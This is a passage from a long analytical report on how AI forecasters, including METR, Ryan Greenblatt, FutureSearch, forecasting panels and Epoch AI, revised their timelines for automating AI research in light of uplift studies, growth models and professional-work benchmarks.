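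The 80% figure is weaker than the 1.9x. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

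Three weeks later, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Tadepalli developed his objection about experimental compute. He argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase it in proportion to AI's uplift. Under Greenblatt's rule, if AI labor alone had tripled the speed of Anthropic's software progress, it would have had to multiply researchers' labor by 7.4. If Anthropic had also raised experimental compute in step with AI's help, tripling both labor and compute would have been enough. The extra labor alone would then have made progress only 1.8 times as fast, which is less than half of the gain. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below 50%.

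METR could reply that AI deserves some credit for that part too, since Anthropic would have had less reason to add the computing power if AI had not made its researchers faster. The distinction still matters for a forecast because better AI can raise labor again with the next model, while more experimental compute requires more chips or diverting them from other uses.

Readers can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted much of the relevant evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and the reasons for attributing the current pace mainly to AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

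## Ryan Greenblatt, FutureSearch and forecasting panels

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control. Kwa and Tadepalli both borrowed his rule for converting extra labor into research speed, and Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 the day after talking with Greenblatt. In August 2025, a month after METR published its developer trial, Greenblatt moved his own forecast to a later date, and in spring 2026 he moved it earlier again. He explained both changes in detail and did not give the trial as a reason for either.

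### Greenblatt's August 2025 revision

Greenblatt forecasts when AI research and development will be fully automated, meaning that a leading AI company could dismiss everyone doing this work and slow down by only about 5%. At the start of 2025 he gave this a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered these figures to 15% and 45%.

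Greenblatt had thought reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, might bring a jump in 2025. That could have taken AI to a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but AI did not reach it. The time horizon METR measures doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Greenblatt suspected that OpenAI's o3 had given the trend a one-time boost, and he expected a doubling every 170 days for the next two years.

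At that pace, AI would take about four more years, until August 2029, to succeed at one-month tasks 80% of the time. He thought automating all research engineering would take about another two years, and automating the rest of AI research a further three months to a year and a half, which gives an end date between late 2031 and early 2033. Delays of this kind have long tails, so the median for the whole sequence is somewhat later than the sum of the estimates for each step, which fits a 45% chance by the start of 2033.

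Greenblatt's 2029 figure fell further than his 2033 figure because it depended on unusually fast progress. AI would have to double its time horizon every 96 days to reach one-month tasks by the start of 2028, and he put the chance of that at about 25%. Even then, he thought one more year would probably be too short. Steady progress made him more confident that the trend would last, which was a reason to raise the 2033 figure, but he gave more weight to the absence of a jump in progress.

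This calculation accounts for real work only through the two-year gap after one-month tasks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which he wrote that November, Greenblatt explained that he expects a gap because METR's tasks are easier for AI than messy work inside an AI company, and because the engineers METR timed were good but not the best. He also expects AI to lack some rarely needed skills long after it can do most of the job. He guessed that a model's horizon on engineering tasks inside an AI company was about half its METR horizon.

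METR's trial bears on the same gap, and Greenblatt had commented on its design and drafts. But he did not mention it in August and based the change in his probabilities on benchmark progress. When Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked him for a key piece of evidence behind his forecasts, he also began with what AI could currently do, including software tasks of an hour to an hour and a half.

In an online comment that is evidently his, Kokotajlo attributed his August move to 2029 mainly to a better timelines model, but also to "METR's downlift study" and to GPT-5 being on trend. The AI Futures Project's dated list omits the trial, so field evidence played a somewhat larger part in his forecast than the list suggests.

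### The results that would change his mind

In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025), Greenblatt examined a claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged. He guessed that even a 90% share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort. A reader who expected at least a 4x gain asked how much this guess relied on METR's trial. The argument about low-value code doesn't depend on the trial, although the trial's result is consistent with it.

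In his November essay, Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. He also described how he would respond to different outcomes in 2026.

| Outcome in 2026 | Greenblatt's planned response |
|---|---|
| AI makes engineers at AI companies about 1.75x as fast by December and handles nearly day-long tasks (his expectation) | Slightly later dates |
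| AI makes them about 3x as fast by June and usually completes multi-week tasks | Median for full automation of AI research moves to about mid-2029 |
| AI gives them no serious speed-up by late 2026, or slows them down | Later dates, and a higher chance that powerful AI is far off |

In the third row, he commits to responding to a result like METR's, but only if it comes from engineers inside AI companies. He did not explain this limit, but the obvious reason is that his forecast concerns those engineers and not METR's open-source maintainers. He acknowledged that it might be hard to establish how much AI was speeding up the engineers at AI companies.

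### Why he moved earlier in 2026

By April 2026, Greenblatt had nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he put it at about 26%, almost exactly where he had started 15 months earlier. He also forecast a somewhat weaker milestone, AI R&D parity, which a company reaches when it would be better off losing all its human researchers than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave parity a 30% chance by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030.

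He gave several reasons for the change. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 performed well above his expectations, and Opus 4.6 then exceeded them again. He also expected AI companies to increase training compute substantially in 2026. The largest mistake he admitted was underestimating AI on software tasks that it can check easily and that need few new ideas. He had expected AI's 50% horizon on these tasks to be about four times its horizon on METR's tasks, but now put the ratio at around 20.

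This is because an AI can write tests for such a task and revise its work until they pass, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. Much of the work in METR's trial could not be checked this way, because passing the tests was not enough to satisfy a maintainer. AI can therefore slow developers down on that kind of work and still have very long time horizons on work that is easy to check.

Greenblatt gave AI agents two software projects that he estimated would take 3 to 30 person-years. He spent one to two hours writing guidance and occasionally reminded the agents of their priorities. They completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, although the code quality was low. On a hard AI research task, where ideas mattered more, they made a few days' to a little over a week's progress. These tasks are closer to real work than a benchmark is, but Greenblatt estimated the human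 times himself, and nobody did the same work by hand. The test gives evidence of what AI can do, but it didn't measure how much AI helps people at work.

He also listed evidence against shorter timelines. He thought AI's judgement was poor in many fields and improving much more slowly than its general skill, and he had watched AI do "a lot of stupid stuff" when he tried to automate research projects. AI's time horizons on ordinary tasks inside AI companies were still two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

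In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, a reader questioned whether METR's trend could justify so large a change in Greenblatt's forecast. At the newer pace of 125 days per doubling, AI would reach one-month tasks in February 2029, only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had calculated in August, but his median for full automation had moved by about two years. Greenblatt replied that he also expected progress to be faster, AI to help more with research, and doublings to start getting easier sooner. Most of the change therefore came from what he expected beyond the measured trend.

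### His estimates of uplift

Greenblatt's estimates of present uplift rose over the same period.

| Date | Engineering at leading AI companies | All research labor | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Below 1.3x | | |
| Start of 2026 | 1.4x | | |
| Start of April 2026 | 1.6x | | 1.15x to 1.2x |
| Later in April, after the Claude Mythos Preview announcement | 1.75x | 1.55x | |
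| August 2026, as Kokotajlo reported it | | 1.7x | |

In *My picture of the present in AI* (Redwood Research, 2026), Greenblatt explained why his speedup estimates are much lower than many engineers' own. AI can cut the human time on some tasks by a factor of 3 to 10, so engineers choose more of those tasks, including some they would otherwise have skipped. Engineers who estimate how long this week's work would have taken without AI therefore get a huge number. Greenblatt instead asks how much faster a company's staff would have to work without AI for the company to value that speed as much as its AI tools.

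His two April estimates, for research labor and overall progress, are consistent under his rule. Raising 1.55 to the power 0.55 gives 1.27, the speed-up in research on algorithms. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more training compute, so the overall pace is ⅔ × 1.27 + ⅓, or about 1.18x.

Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that if the 4x gain Anthropic's staff had reported were true in his sense, his median forecast for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3. By his rule, a 4x labor gain makes overall progress 1.75 times as fast, but he would move his date mainly because AI that useful must already be close to doing the whole job. He also thought that people at Anthropic would move their dates later if the true figure turned out to be low, and that sceptics would respond to credible measurements too.

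Greenblatt's April estimate of 1.75x uplift for engineering matched what he had forecast for December, so it came about eight months earlier than he had expected. He did not give uplift as one of his main reasons for moving his dates, though, and he called the April figures low-confidence guesses. Kokotajlo drew on Greenblatt's 1.7x for his own 2x estimate in August, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than two separate measurements would be.

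In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt also wrote that he saw no large and widespread labor-market effects from AI, apart from weaker demand for junior software engineers. He had just moved his forecast dates earlier, so he evidently did not take the lack of larger effects as a sign that automation was far away.

### FutureSearch's dissent

FutureSearch contributed the most cautious Superhuman Coder forecast to *AI 2027*. Its team expected the milestone to take about three times as long as their co-authors forecast, because of research bottlenecks, pressure to build commercial products and government intervention. Its forecasters could test these claims without running a trial with programmers.

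In *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch revisited the AI 2027 forecast, starting from a podcast interview with Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher. Asked what would take a decade and what the bottlenecks were, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work." That is a practitioner's judgement about agents. FutureSearch cited no field measurement and added no tests or records of its own experience with agents.

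Schwarz relied instead on what five companies appeared to be working on. He judged that Anthropic was concentrating on speeding up its own research with coding agents, while OpenAI had moved towards consumer products such as its Sora video app. Google DeepMind had not changed course, and he saw little interest in automated research at xAI or Meta. He reasoned that a fast takeoff was less likely if only Anthropic was racing to automate its research, because Anthropic was also the most likely to slow down for safety. He called this "light" evidence for FutureSearch's original view.

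The scenario in *AI 2027* requires only one company to automate its research, so the distraction of four rivals is a weak objection if a fifth is serious. METR's later findings at Anthropic give this point some empirical support. FutureSearch also counted its co-authors' later dates as light support for its own forecast, but Lifland's dates had moved mostly because of corrections to a model, which were unrelated to consumer products or government.

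One of the quotations FutureSearch collected may be a direct response to the developer trial. In July 2025 Nikola Jurkovic called a new result "one of the most important results for my personal timelines to date". He wrote that it was a big part of why his median forecast for AI that could automate more than 95% of the remote jobs of 2022 had moved from about three years away to about four. FutureSearch does not identify the result, but the trial is the most likely candidate because METR published it that month.

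In April 2026, Schwarz moved his own forecast from 2032 to 2031 in FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), mostly for political reasons. The US Department of Defense had signed a contract with Anthropic and later labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which reminded him of the AI 2027 scenario's account of AI companies and the government. He was also struck that Claude Mythos Preview, like a model in the scenario, had become a strong hacker as a side effect of getting better at coding, and that Anthropic had limited access to it.

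Only the hacking result is closely relevant to when AI will outdo the best programmers. Schwarz still considered the bottlenecks in FutureSearch's original forecast real but now doubted that they would delay development much. He did not cite uplift or agents' performance on paid work.

### Asking forecasters in advance

In his table of planned responses, Greenblatt tried to say beforehand what evidence would count. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, had tried this with a group in August 2025. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot with 8 people experienced in AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

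The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR defined this as effective compute growing by at least as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The organizers then asked participants to forecast again, supposing that particular results had come in.

| Assumed result | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
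| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, while the experts' median barely changed. Most of the disagreement about speed therefore depended on whether AI could do long research projects. Both groups thought a strong score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would be uninformative, because many already expected AI to master it by 2027.

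The groups stayed far apart on the consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use halving or doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold acceleration did not close that gap. METR warned that some medians were fragile because the sample was small and participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. None of the assumed results METR described concerned how much AI speeds up people at work, so the pilot doesn't show how participants would have responded to a developer trial.

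### Economists and expert panels

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its co-authors surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The economists gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario for 2030, in which AI completes coding tasks that take a person five days, and a 14% chance to a rapid one, in which AI outperforms every software engineer. Their combined 61% was almost the same as the AI experts' 62%. The economists nevertheless expected economic output, productivity and the share of people in the labor force to stay close to existing trends.

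Respondents mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population, geopolitical trouble, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Some noted that earlier technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity after coming into wide use. Someone who holds this view has little reason to revise a capability forecast when labor statistics stay flat, because they already expected flat statistics alongside capable AI. Respondents expected a clear break only in the rapid scenario, with labor force participation falling from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030. The survey had a single round, so it does not show whether respondents revised their forecasts.

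The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers every month. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a wave about the idea that AI could speed up its own development. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers another, about AI's possible benefits.

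The eighth wave, in June 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the panel's opening round, about AI's impact on society by 2040. The wave also asked for AGI dates and forecasts of METR's time horizon, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Comparing the two sets of answers can show how far opinion moved in a year, but attributing the movement to a field result would require panelists to name that result.

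The AI 2025 forecasting survey asked for predictions that people could check within a year. Participants expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88%, and it reached 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. These errors run opposite to the usual complaint that benchmark scores rise quickly while practical use lags. No change in forecasters' AI timelines can be traced to these results.

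Metaculus, a public website that combines many people's predictions, is even harder to interpret. A reader of the AI Futures Project's newsletter noted that Metaculus's median date for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September 2026, but gave no cause, and one reading can't show whether the date had moved. Even a clear change could mislead because, as FutureSearch's *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out, the combined date can change when different people start forecasting, even if nobody has changed their mind. This evidence is therefore not enough to attribute any movement on Metaculus to the developer trial or any other field measurement.

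## Epoch AI: a growth model, staff essays and professional-task tests

In its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI published Erdil's personal forecast that remote work would be fully automated in about 20 years. The newsletter carries a notice that its essays are "not necessarily endorsed by Epoch as a whole". Epoch also built a formal model of how AI could change the world economy and tests AI systems on real work. Field evidence has informed the staff's conclusions more than the model's results.

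### How GATE works

Epoch released GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, on 21 March 2025. Erdil started the project and built the early prototype. Anson Ho, who later wrote several of the essays, helped set the parameters. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment buys computing power, which lets AI do a larger share of the world's tasks. This automation raises output, and part of the extra output funds more investment.

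The money goes into chips and data centers, research on better chips, and research on better software. Both kinds of research follow the same rule:

g = θ · E^(−φ) · I^λ

E is the efficiency of chips or software, g is the rate at which it grows, I is yearly research spending, and θ sets the scale. The exponent φ slows growth as efficiency rises. The exponent λ is 0.14 by default, so doubling research spending makes efficiency grow only about 10% faster. Better software gets more out of every chip already in use, whereas better chips help only those who buy new ones. Effective compute is physical computing power times software efficiency, as in the AI Futures Project's model.

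Some of the effective compute goes to training, which determines the share of tasks AI can do, f:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

C is the effective compute behind the most capable AI, adjusted for letting it work longer on each task. T is the effective compute at which AI can do every task, which Epoch sets at 10^36.5 arithmetic operations. Below a threshold C₀ of about 3.6 × 10^30 operations, f stays at 10%. Between C₀ and T, each tenfold increase in C adds about 15 percentage points to f. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Letting AI work longer can multiply the effective compute by about 300, which is still a factor of 230 below C₀.

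The rest of the effective compute runs "digital workers", which GATE adds to the human workers on any task that AI can do. A digital worker needs 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest, a figure Epoch derived from an estimate of the human brain's computing power. GATE combines the tasks with the same formula that the AI Futures Project applies to coding, but its exponent ρ is −0.65 instead of −2, which makes it easier for plentiful work on one task to make up for scarce work on another. If AI labor on the automated tasks were unlimited and people moved to the other tasks, total labor would grow by a factor of (1 − f)^(−2.54). Output would grow by that factor to the power 0.65 if the stock of buildings and machines stayed the same.

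| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest possible gain in labor | Largest possible gain in output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 50% | 5.8x | 3.1x |
| 90% | about 350x | about 45x |

Automating a tenth of an economy's tasks raises output by at most about a fifth, which is what six years of ordinary growth at 3% a year produces.

In Epoch AI's GATE model, a single imagined planner makes all investment decisions to maximize consumption over time. By default, the planner is certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task. In the launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reported that investment in computing power could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the current level. Even on conservative settings, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During that period, the economy would grow 2 to 20 times as fast as its usual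 3% a year.

The team acknowledged that some results were unrealistic. With default settings, the model has the world immediately spend 20% of its output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, although the model's starting figures for chips and research total about $0.3 trillion. The team blamed the assumption that software alone can replace people at every task, when many tasks would also need robots. It advised readers to treat the results as qualitative, not as precise predictions.

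### Where observed data enter the model

Epoch used statistics about work to set one parameter, the initial 10% share of automated tasks. Spending on computing rose to about 0.1% of world output by the 2000s, and GATE's equations match that level if computers can do about a tenth of all tasks. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo had also used the labor share of income, productivity by sector and the movement of workers to estimate how automation changed the mix of tasks in production, and found a net change of about 10% between 1987 and 2017. These productivity and labor data end five years before ChatGPT. The value of ρ comes from older published estimates for the whole economy.

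The most influential parameters have less support. Epoch AI's documentation lists these as T, the distance between C₀ and T, and the returns to research. T comes from Cotra's 2020 report, which used the human brain and evolution to estimate the compute needed for transformative AI. Epoch considers values of T from 10^33 to 10^41 operations plausible, and says it has only "weak evidence" for the distance between C₀ and T.

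In late November 2026 the documentation still gave the defaults of the March 2025 paper and described an analysis of which parameters matter most as a future plan. The paper is inconsistent in a few places, giving that distance as both 0.52 and 0.55, but the discrepancy does not come from a later revision. Epoch did not revise the model in response to the field evidence of 2025 and 2026.

A weak field result in 2025 would have been a poor reason to change the defaults. Epoch expresses the distance between C₀ and T as a fraction of the distance from the 2025 training run to T, so a higher fraction means automation starts sooner. The table assumes compute grows 100,000-fold per decade, which Epoch takes as the current trend.

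| Fraction | Where it stands in Epoch's range | Extra compute needed before AI can do any new task | Time needed at the current trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Low end | about 10,000x | 8 years |
| 0.55 | Default | about 230x | 5 years |
| 0.8 | High end | None; AI could already do about 14% of tasks in 2025 | None |

GATE's planner invests far more than companies do today, so the wait is shorter in the model's own runs. But the default setting already implies some years in which AI improves without taking over new tasks, which is consistent with flat labor statistics. Evidence that AI had begun to do new kinds of work by 2026 would favor a higher fraction over the default.

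METR's developer trial doesn't fit naturally into GATE, because in GATE an AI either replaces a person on a task or can't do the task. An outside reviewer's report on Epoch AI's website praised the model's treatment of bottlenecks but criticized it for fixing the relation between human and AI labor. AI might at first make experienced workers more valuable and later manage or replace them. The reviewer thought that letting ρ change over time could overturn many of the model's qualitative predictions.

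### The 2025 essays

Erdil published his essay on long timelines on 26 April 2025, five weeks after GATE. He first considered which trend to extrapolate, arguing that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work and that labor's share of the US economy, if extrapolated, would put full automation a century or more away. He thought revenue was the most reliable measure, and Nvidia's revenue the best series, because Nvidia sells chips to both AI companies and large technology firms.

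To estimate a date, Erdil chose a revenue figure that would correspond to full automation. Americans earn about $7.4 trillion a year in jobs that people can do from home. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, which suggests $30 trillion worldwide. He reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate.

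He expected growth to slow. Since early 2023 Nvidia's annualized revenue had risen by a steady $20 billion each quarter, and at that pace it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. He considered that much too pessimistic and chose a middle path, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast.

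Forecasters with shorter timelines expect AI to speed up its own development before it has automated much else. Erdil saw only about a 10% chance of a tenfold speedup over the next decade, because he thought the need for experiments and real-world data would slow research. He also estimated that AI companies earned about $10,000 a year per high-end chip. That figure had not grown since ChatGPT came out, even though AI had become far more capable, so all the revenue growth had come from adding chips.

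Erdil's forecast therefore included weak economic effects from the start, so he had less reason than others to revise it when field studies found limited impact. New evidence matters to his forecast mainly if it shows whether the slowdown he expected has begun. Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth in early 2026 suggests that it had not begun there, although one AI developer's sales are a different measure from Nvidia's. His dates also depend heavily on the milestone. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median for US economic growth above 5% a year was 30 to 35 years away or more.

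Ho took up the same mismatch a week later in Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?*, published on 2 May 2025. The essay starts from METR's finding that the best AI could do hour-long tasks half the time. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them. Ho thought some people might be underusing AI, but he considered three other causes more fundamental.

METR measures time horizons on software tasks, and horizons in other fields can differ by orders of magnitude. A similar analysis based on chess would have given early-1990s AI a horizon of hours or days. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, the best AI at the time of the comparison scored a little over 40%, while people scored about 73%.

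Many jobs also need better than a 50% success rate. Ho calculated from METR's curve that the time horizon at a 99% success rate would be less than a minute. He added that people fail at long tasks too, though often because they are bored, interrupted or working outside their field.

His last reason was that real tasks require knowledge that AI doesn't have. An AI can write a polite reply to a job offer, but it doesn't know whether Ho wants the job. METR's developers reported the same problem a few months later.

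Neither essay responded to the July trial, which came later. Ho advised readers to rely more on how fast METR's time horizon was doubling than on its current length, which leaves a trend-based forecast largely intact. He did not use the mismatch to set a later date.

Another Epoch essay from 2025, *The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts*, partly blamed benchmark design for the gap between scores and economic impact. According to the essay, researchers had underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 2016, few people working on language models expected them to do economically useful work, so researchers designed cheap, simple tests. If that is right, the gap reveals little about how far AI is from doing real jobs, because the old tests weren't designed to measure that.

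Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* goes further and gives a general reason to set field evidence aside. In 2013 Frey and Osborne predicted which jobs computers would take over, assuming that programmers would have to plan for every contingency. Generative AI later contradicted another prediction extrapolated from the technology of its day. The essay favors reasoning from first principles, as Ray Kurzweil did in 1999 when he used an estimate of the brain's computing power and the falling price of chips to predict human-level AI in 2029. A forecaster who takes this view can disregard good field results as well as bad ones.

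### Ho's three tasks

Nine months after his first essay, Ho tested AI on work that he or his colleagues had done. For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (6 February 2026), he chose three tasks that he expected to be hard for AI and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get an AI agent to do it. He then estimated when AI would produce something he would be willing to use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by the end of 2026 | Date of a 50% chance |
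|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for GATE | A working site whose results were far from the real model's | 10% | Late 2027 or early 2028 |
| Write a newsletter article from supplied data | So many errors that Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

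He forecast the date for the website task by extrapolating METR's time horizon, which stood at about six hours. He expected it to double about twice a year, but METR's newer data showed faster growth, which would favor an earlier date. For the article-moving task, he used METR's much shorter horizons for screen work, which grow at about the same pace as the others.

He could find no trend for writing, so he relied on judgement. He expected AI companies to concentrate on more profitable work. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with a median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Writing is also hard to score automatically, which makes it harder to train AI to write well.

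These forecasts come directly from field evidence, although that evidence is one person's judgement of three tasks. Ho did not conclude that AI would take his job by 2029. Once AI can do one part of a job, people spend their time on the parts that remain, and he thought this could go on for "a handful more years". He warned that forecasts of when AI will do a job are likely to be too early if they reduce the job to a single task.

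The essay mentions studies of AI uplift only in passing. Ho was more direct about GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work. AI had already beaten the test's human baseline while the economic effects of AI remained small, so Ho concluded that the test was falling short as an early indicator of automation.

### Two tests of professional work

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI's output with a professional's, but they gave very different scores. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the two benchmarks in a February review for Epoch, *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*

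| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI |
| Size | 240 projects | 1,320 tasks |
| Origin | Real projects that freelancers had sold on Upwork | Tasks that experts devised for the test |
| Kind of work | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
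| Judging | Experts decide whether AI's work is at least as good | Experts choose the better work or declare a tie |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% (60% wins, 14% ties) |

The Remote Labor Index uses past work bought from freelancers who had each logged at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork, a freelancing website. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the freelancer's finished work. One project, which took 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five product animations. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments. Clients had originally paid an average of $600 per project. Because judges had to be able to assess the results by looking or listening, multimedia work makes up a far larger share of the index than of remote work as a whole.

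OpenAI instead began with the nine industries that contribute most to US output and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim based on two investigators' notes. Every task includes the information needed to complete it, apart from what AI can look up on the web.

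Several differences between the tests could explain the gap between 4% and 74%, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributes. AI is weaker at images, sound and video than at text. The freelance projects also take about four times as long as the other test's tasks, and their details come from real clients. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* likewise attributes the gap to the tasks' content and context.

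Agents were also limited by time and tools in the first Remote Labor Index evaluations. They had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, and professional programs such as Photoshop did not run on the test computers. The benchmark's makers later added software and allowed much more time, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%.

| Date reported | AI system | Remote Labor Index score |
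|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first figure comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the test, and the last two rows come from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2. The makers upgraded the tools before the 4% results, so the upgrade can't explain the tenfold rise that followed.

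The index makes such a jump likely because it counts a near miss as a failure. AI can improve for years while nearly every project still fails, and then many projects pass within a short time once its work approaches the professional's standard. The 2.5% score in 2025 was good evidence that AI could not yet do this work, but it gave little indication of how long that would last. A forecaster who had lengthened a timeline by years because of that score would have had to shorten it again within about a year.

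A score of 41.3% is also closer to human performance than it appears, because a second freelancer of equal skill would match or beat the first only about half the time, or somewhat more often if there are ties. The average may still hide large differences between kinds of project, with AI matching professionals on some and failing completely on others.

Brand and Burnham expected scores on both tests to rise with AI's practical usefulness, but they did not think even very high scores would mean AI could replace whole jobs. In both tests the AI receives one complete set of instructions and delivers one result, whereas real clients change their minds, answer questions and ask for corrections. The reviewers thought that people in the tested professions would delegate more and spend more of their time checking, much as programmers already did.

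Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in the SemiAnalysis newsletter article *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to GDPval choosing fields by their share of the economy, because the best models cost too much for many ordinary tasks. Their own test covers 11 fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, including chip design and AI research. GDPval's broad range of fields suits forecasts of remote work in general, but forecasts of automated AI research need tasks closer to that work.

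### How forecasters used the two tests

Ho cited GDPval in a dated forecast as a reason to look for better evidence. Neither test is an input to Kwa's model, the AI Futures Project's models or GATE, which came out before both tests.

The other models forecast the automation of coding and AI research, which are only loosely related to freelance animation. The Remote Labor Index is closer to Erdil's milestone, but a modeller would still have to decide which score counts as full automation.

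Between February and November 2026 the best score rose from 4% to 41.3%, so the odds of success grew about 17-fold in nine months. If the odds grew by the same factor again, the score would pass 90% by August 2027. That forecast would cover only the 240 self-contained projects, not what Ho and Brand and Burnham describe as the rest of the job.

The rise also addresses only part of Erdil's argument. He expected AI to become slower and more expensive as it took on long, multimedia work, and he based his 20-year estimate partly on how much computing power the world could afford by then. The Remote Labor Index shows that AI quickly got better at such work, but it doesn't measure whether the world has enough chips to do all of it.

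### Epoch's tests on its own work

In 2026 Epoch expanded Ho's experiment into the Epoch Automation Reports, a set of tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported the first results on 26 October in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The models had to find the relevant context and use the same kinds of tools as the staff, and Epoch judged them by the standards it applies to human work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting about 65% of the scoring criteria.

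The authors gave several reasons why benchmark scores run ahead of economic effects. Designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier AI could do rather than on what people can do. They prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train their models for particular tests.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real Epoch tasks. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. This is consistent with the 65% score from October, because partial credit can add up without any finished work. If an article must meet ten requirements and AI meets six or seven, someone still has to find and fix the rest. The result is also consistent with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where the AI has a complete brief and needs no knowledge of the organization it works for.

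Organizations can still use work that falls short of an employee's. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports a survey of 1,106 employed US adults, run with the polling company Ipsos, in which one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. That figure is self-reported, and it could rise a long way before AI met Epoch's standard for a whole job.

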